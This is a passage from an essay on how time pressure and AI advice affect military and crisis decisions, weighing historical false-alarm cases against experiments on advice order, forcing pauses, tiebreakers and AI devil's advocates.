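Petrov had a reason to doubt what the machine showed him. The reviewers of the Minab target apparently had none, though they probably had hundreds of times as long. The officers in 1979 also had a second source and knew to check it. The *Vincennes* crew had the right data on board, but it wasn't on the screen their captain was watching. A minute or two seems to be enough when a second source is close at hand and someone's job is to check it. Otherwise, even two days may not be enough. The Patriot case is the main evidence that a very short deadline can do harm by itself. The West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice within seconds, but they were trained and could see the aircraft they were judging.

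This pattern rests on five cases, and hindsight makes it look clearer than it is. After any disaster, investigators can find evidence that somebody ignored, but they seldom list the misleading evidence that the same people were right to ignore.

Disasters also leave much better records than successes. Suppose that officers accept a machine's output without checking it in 90% of decisions, and that checking makes no difference to the result. Inquiries would still find unchecked output in nine disasters out of ten, and it would look like the cause. To learn whether checking helps, researchers would need to know how often officers skipped it when nothing went wrong, and armed forces rarely publish that.

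The American warning system is a partial exception. After the false alarm of 1979 and others in June 1980, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported that in 18 months the system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way, along with about 3,700 lesser ones. Officers dismissed all of them, a far better record than the two or three famous cases suggest, although acting on even one false alarm would be catastrophic.

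Some failures also stay hidden. The world learned about Minab because the building was full of children. If the military had fired missiles at an empty warehouse because of the same outdated database, it might have recorded a destroyed Revolutionary Guard facility and counted the strike as one of Maven's successes.

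## Ways of giving advice that protect deliberation

The NORAD officers recognised the 1979 alarm as false in about six minutes because they knew to check with the satellite and radar sites and could ask them directly. Governments could try to build similar checks into the way they use AI advice. At the port, for example, the staff could hold back the program's recommendation until the leader has formed her own view, or have the program criticise the option she favours instead of recommending one. Researchers have tested several such methods, though mostly on people with much less at stake.

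### Advice before or after a first judgment

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the order of advice matters when people are in a hurry. Participants played doctors treating aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and rules for choosing its medicine. The best medicine earned a full point, and an acceptable one earned half a point. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short explanation for each recommendation.

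Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer before they saw it and could then change their answer. Another group got a random mix of advice first, advice second and no advice, and a control group had no AI.

In one experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, people kept hurrying even without a timer, which blurred the comparison. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or with none. People with timers had a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle but could take longer.

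| | Average score (no timer / timer) | Seconds per puzzle (no timer / timer) | Followed faulty advice (no timer / timer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice second | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Without a timer, the three ways of giving advice produced no significant differences. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who saw it second, but they more often followed faulty advice, which here includes suggestions of medicines that were acceptable but not the best. The two groups scored about the same, probably because those who saw the advice first also followed good advice more often.

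Showing the advice first probably saves time because people can check whether the AI's explanation fits the symptoms without considering the other medicines. People who answer first have to solve the puzzle and then evaluate the advice. That takes longer, but it gives them an independent answer to compare with the AI's.

The value of those 14 seconds depends on how many decisions someone has to make. At the speeds in the table, a hurried person could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn 22 points with advice first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points with advice second. An officer sorting hundreds of radar contacts might reasonably want the advice first. The leader at the port has only one decision to make, and she would lose no time by writing down her own view during the minute the program takes to answer.

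Some people benefit more than others from answering first. On hard puzzles with a timer, participants who tended to follow faulty advice scored 55% when they saw the advice before answering and 70% when they answered first. The rest did about equally well either way. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample. But participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, so a government might learn from exercises which officials most need to answer first.

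More recent work supports the idea that early advice has more influence, though not the finding about time. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading an AI summary and customers' own reviews. The summary swayed people more when they read it first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them. Nobody was in a hurry and there were no right answers, so the study is far from a replication of the alien experiment, but it does suggest that the leader should read the harbour's own report before the program's summary of it.

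Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects deliberation only partly. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, everyone answered first, and a time limit still made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on AI less when they had less time to reconsider their first answer. If the leader forms a view and then has only seconds to look at the program's, she may also ignore good advice.

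### Forcing a first answer or a pause

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for measures that interrupt a quick reaction and make someone think. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

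When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With one of the forcing measures, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without an AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing measures recovered less than half the lost accuracy. The three measures did not differ significantly from one another.

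Forcing also makes people less accurate when the AI is right. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy after correct advice from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes forcing for reducing reliance on correct advice as well as on wrong advice.

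Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. By a rough calculation, if all mistakes do equal damage, the gains and losses balance when the AI is right 79% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, forcing is worthwhile only if a mistake made when the AI is wrong does more than five times as much damage as one made when it is right. That could easily be true of warning shots, but probably not of a plan for refuelling patrol boats.

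Users may resist these measures. Buçinca and colleagues found that the people who most liked and trusted the system did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less willing to use the system again (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A leader who finds the pause irritating can also order her staff to switch it off.

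Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the bias that AI advice caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Judging a rival's intentions is more like predicting violence than like finding the carbohydrates on a plate, so this failure matters more for crises than its brief mention might suggest.

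More time to think may not be enough either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to accept wrong advice more often. A pause is more likely to help if people have to use it for a task, such as writing down what they would choose and why.

The AI could also leave out the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns medical emergencies, describes a proposed shift towards systems that give people information and let them draw their own conclusions. It cites evidence that people think more deeply about an AI's explanation when it comes without a recommendation. The program at the port could show the ships' course, the legal position and the risks of each option without recommending warning shots. The leader would then have to do more of the reasoning herself, which might take up much of the time the program had saved.

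### Separate answers and a tiebreaker

A person and an AI could also each answer without seeing the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which the answer stands if the two agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The rule was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice in the usual way. The usual method did worse because people stuck to their first opinions. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker chose the AI's answer 71% of the time.

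But the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses on average, though they might not if a single mistake could start a war.

The rule needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the port, the admiral who heads the navy could judge the ships' intentions while the program did the same, and the foreign minister could settle any disagreement. Settling it would take only a few minutes if the minister had read the same reports. Accepting an answer because the admiral and the program agree is riskier, since both may be using the same outdated database.

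### AI as a critic

An AI critic argues against the leading option instead of recommending one. People acting as "devil's advocates" have long done this to test a group's view. In Chiang, Lu and colleagues' *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An AI gave each group a prediction, and in most groups a language model then argued against either that prediction or the majority's opinion. The language model either asked questions at the start or joined in throughout.

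Of the four types of critic tested, only the one that attacked the AI's prediction and kept taking part in the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. It was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and with four tests, there was up to about a one-in-five chance that at least one critic would pass the usual threshold by luck.

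None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, which is the main thing a leader would want a critic to do. The gain came mostly from cases involving the kinds of defendants the AI had trained on. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left one kind of defendant out of the training data, and the AI was right about only 37.5% of those cases. The critic did not reliably help with them. It had access to the AI's predictions but not to any information about its training, so it could not warn anyone that the training data lacked this kind of defendant.

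Groups with the successful critic also had longer discussions and rated their own performance lowest, although they performed best. Some participants found the critics repetitive and ignored them. These critics ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably argue better, but a leader might still feel after a good argument that she had decided badly.

The gains were larger in Córdova, Chiang and colleagues' *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), where an AI played devil's advocate, summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and each member's facts alone pointed to a different candidate. The AI did not have the right answer. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

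Governments often face this kind of problem. The naval attaché may know that the warships are escorting a merchant vessel, while the defence minister knows only that they are armed. But Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries or the prompts may have caused the improvement. They also counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, which may explain part of the improvement. The discussions lasted at least five minutes, so the method could fit into the hour available in the port case but not into a one-minute decision.

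Differences in rank can limit how much a critic helps a group. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could reward the junior, and the two ranks had different goals so that they would disagree. Juniors were somewhat more satisfied when an AI raised its own counterarguments. When the AI also presented the junior's objections as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe speaking up (3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without an AI).

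In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so this doesn't show that the seniors were wrong, but it suggests that an AI critic can make a meeting more pleasant without giving dissent much influence. One junior was glad that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI.

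### What fits into an hour, ten minutes or one minute

Leaders can also protect deliberation with procedures that don't depend on the program's design. The table gives a rough judgment of what would be practical at each speed.

| Measure | One hour | Ten minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the advice | Yes, in writing | Yes, in a sentence | Only for simple identifications |
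| AI critic | Yes, with discussion | One round of objections | No |
| Establish the real deadline | Yes | Yes | Only in advance |
| Named person argues against the advice | Yes | Yes, for two minutes | Only one agreed check |
| Separate systems for separate agencies | Yes | Yes, but little time to explain a disagreement | Only as a warning that they disagree |
| State confidence and missing information | Yes | The most important gap | One line on the screen |
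| Rehearse with wrong advice | In advance | In advance | In advance |

The leader can work out when she actually has to decide before anyone asks the program for advice. At the port that is 12:50, which leaves ten minutes to carry out her orders. An adviser who wants to fire at 12:05 would then have to explain what she would lose by waiting 45 minutes. McNamara's deadline in 1962 shows why this is worth asking. It depended on when the missiles became "operational", and ExComm never settled what that meant. The leader could also ask the program the same question with and without the deadline, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's games when there was a time limit. Crews with only one minute to decide need to work out beforehand how long they can safely wait.

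If arguing against the recommendation is someone's job, that person doesn't have to volunteer to contradict the leader. According to the research that Chiang and colleagues review, human devil's advocates can improve a group's decisions, but they are less persuasive than people who believe what they are saying, and they may worry about how the group will treat them. A leader could therefore give the job to whoever already has the most doubts. If the group has ten minutes, the objector might have time to raise only the strongest objection, and if it has one minute, the objector can only make a single check, such as reading the aircraft's altitude twice.

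**Separate systems.** If the navy and the foreign ministry use different programs, a disagreement between them can reveal that the choice is harder than it looks. The programs can run at the same time, so using both needn't delay the advice. But separate programs are of little use if they share training data or a target list. With an error correlation of 0.77, two systems are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.3, to about 1.5. Systems can also affect each other. In the policy report that Erskine prepared, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks suggests that close allies test how their AI systems behave when cooperating and when acting as adversaries.

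Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people how confident an AI is. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model, but in the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain worked no better than giving them an explanation alone.

A list of the information the program lacks may be more useful than a percentage, especially since advice makes people reluctant to admit ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with neither AI advice nor a reward for accuracy withheld judgment 35% of the time. People given the advice did so 1% of the time, or 7% if they were also offered a reward. The program at the port could show above its recommendation that nobody has confirmed whether the ships are escorting a merchant vessel, with the shipping company's telephone number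 beside it. If the leader has ten minutes, she can have someone call.

**Rehearsal with wrong advice.** An officer who uses a program that is wrong once in 100 cases gets very little practice at catching its errors. Exercises can include more errors and give officers immediate feedback on what they missed, as Shaw and Nave did when they helped people reject wrong advice more often. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. Because rehearsal takes place before a crisis, it may be the best protection for people who will have only a minute to decide.

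Instructors would also need to count how often officers reject good advice, or they might train people to distrust everything. They would have to keep the false data well away from live systems, since stray test data caused the NORAD alarm of 1979.

### The risk of losing the initiative

Commanders have good reason to worry about pausing. While the leader at the port listens to an objector, the warships could speed up or spread out, and her patrol boats might lose the chance to block the harbour mouth. A rival that skips these steps can act on its program's advice at once.

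How much harm a pause does depends on what the rival can do with the time. Suppose again that warning shots carry a 30% chance of war and letting the ships in carries a 5% chance. If ten minutes of argument make her five percentage points more likely to let them in, the argument lowers the risk of war by 1.25 percentage points. Judged by that risk alone, the argument is worth having unless the delay adds more than 1.25 points, though she might also care about losing the port. If she still has until 12:50, a discussion that ends at 12:20 may do very little harm.

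She can also prepare while she deliberates. The patrol boats could start their engines and move towards the harbour mouth without orders to fire, so that she can still choose to block it. But the rival may see those preparations as hostile, as the Kaiser did when the Tsar mobilised his Baltic fleet. Someone would have to consider how each move would look to the rival, and the program could help with that.

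A fixed pause is easier to exploit than one that depends on the deadline. If a rival knew that a leader always waited ten minutes, it could plan an operation that took eight. The leader would do better to set a latest time for each decision and let her officers take defensive steps before then. In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala similarly recommends that governments limit their uses of AI-assisted warnings and give priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. A ship that turns away from a suspected missile loses little if the warning is false, so its captain can act on the advice in seconds and wait for better evidence before firing back.
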